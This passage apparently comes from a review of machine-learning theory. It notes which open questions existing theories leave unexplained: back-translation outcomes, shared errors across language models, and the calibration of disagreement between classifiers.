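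None of these theories predicts the outcome of the German–English translation experiment. They all assume a fixed set of training examples, but in back-translation each network changes the other's training inputs. The two-weight model suggests, roughly, that the real target sentences determine some features of the final translators and the starting system can influence the rest. This fits the way clumsy phrasing disappears while consistent mistranslations can survive, but it does not explain why about 27 per cent of the starting differences in quality remained. It also does not predict which starting systems share a basin.

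The theories also do not yet explain why commercial language models share mistakes. Simplicity bias might lead many models to some of the same wrong answers, but the experiments that compared gradient descent with random sampling used small networks and tasks with two classes.

It is also unclear why classifiers often disagree with each other about as often as they are wrong. Jiang and colleagues showed that this follows if a group of runs is calibrated, but their result doesn't explain why training would produce calibrated groups. The theory of lazy training cannot provide a general explanation, because in that theory changing the training answers can raise the error without affecting the spread between runs.
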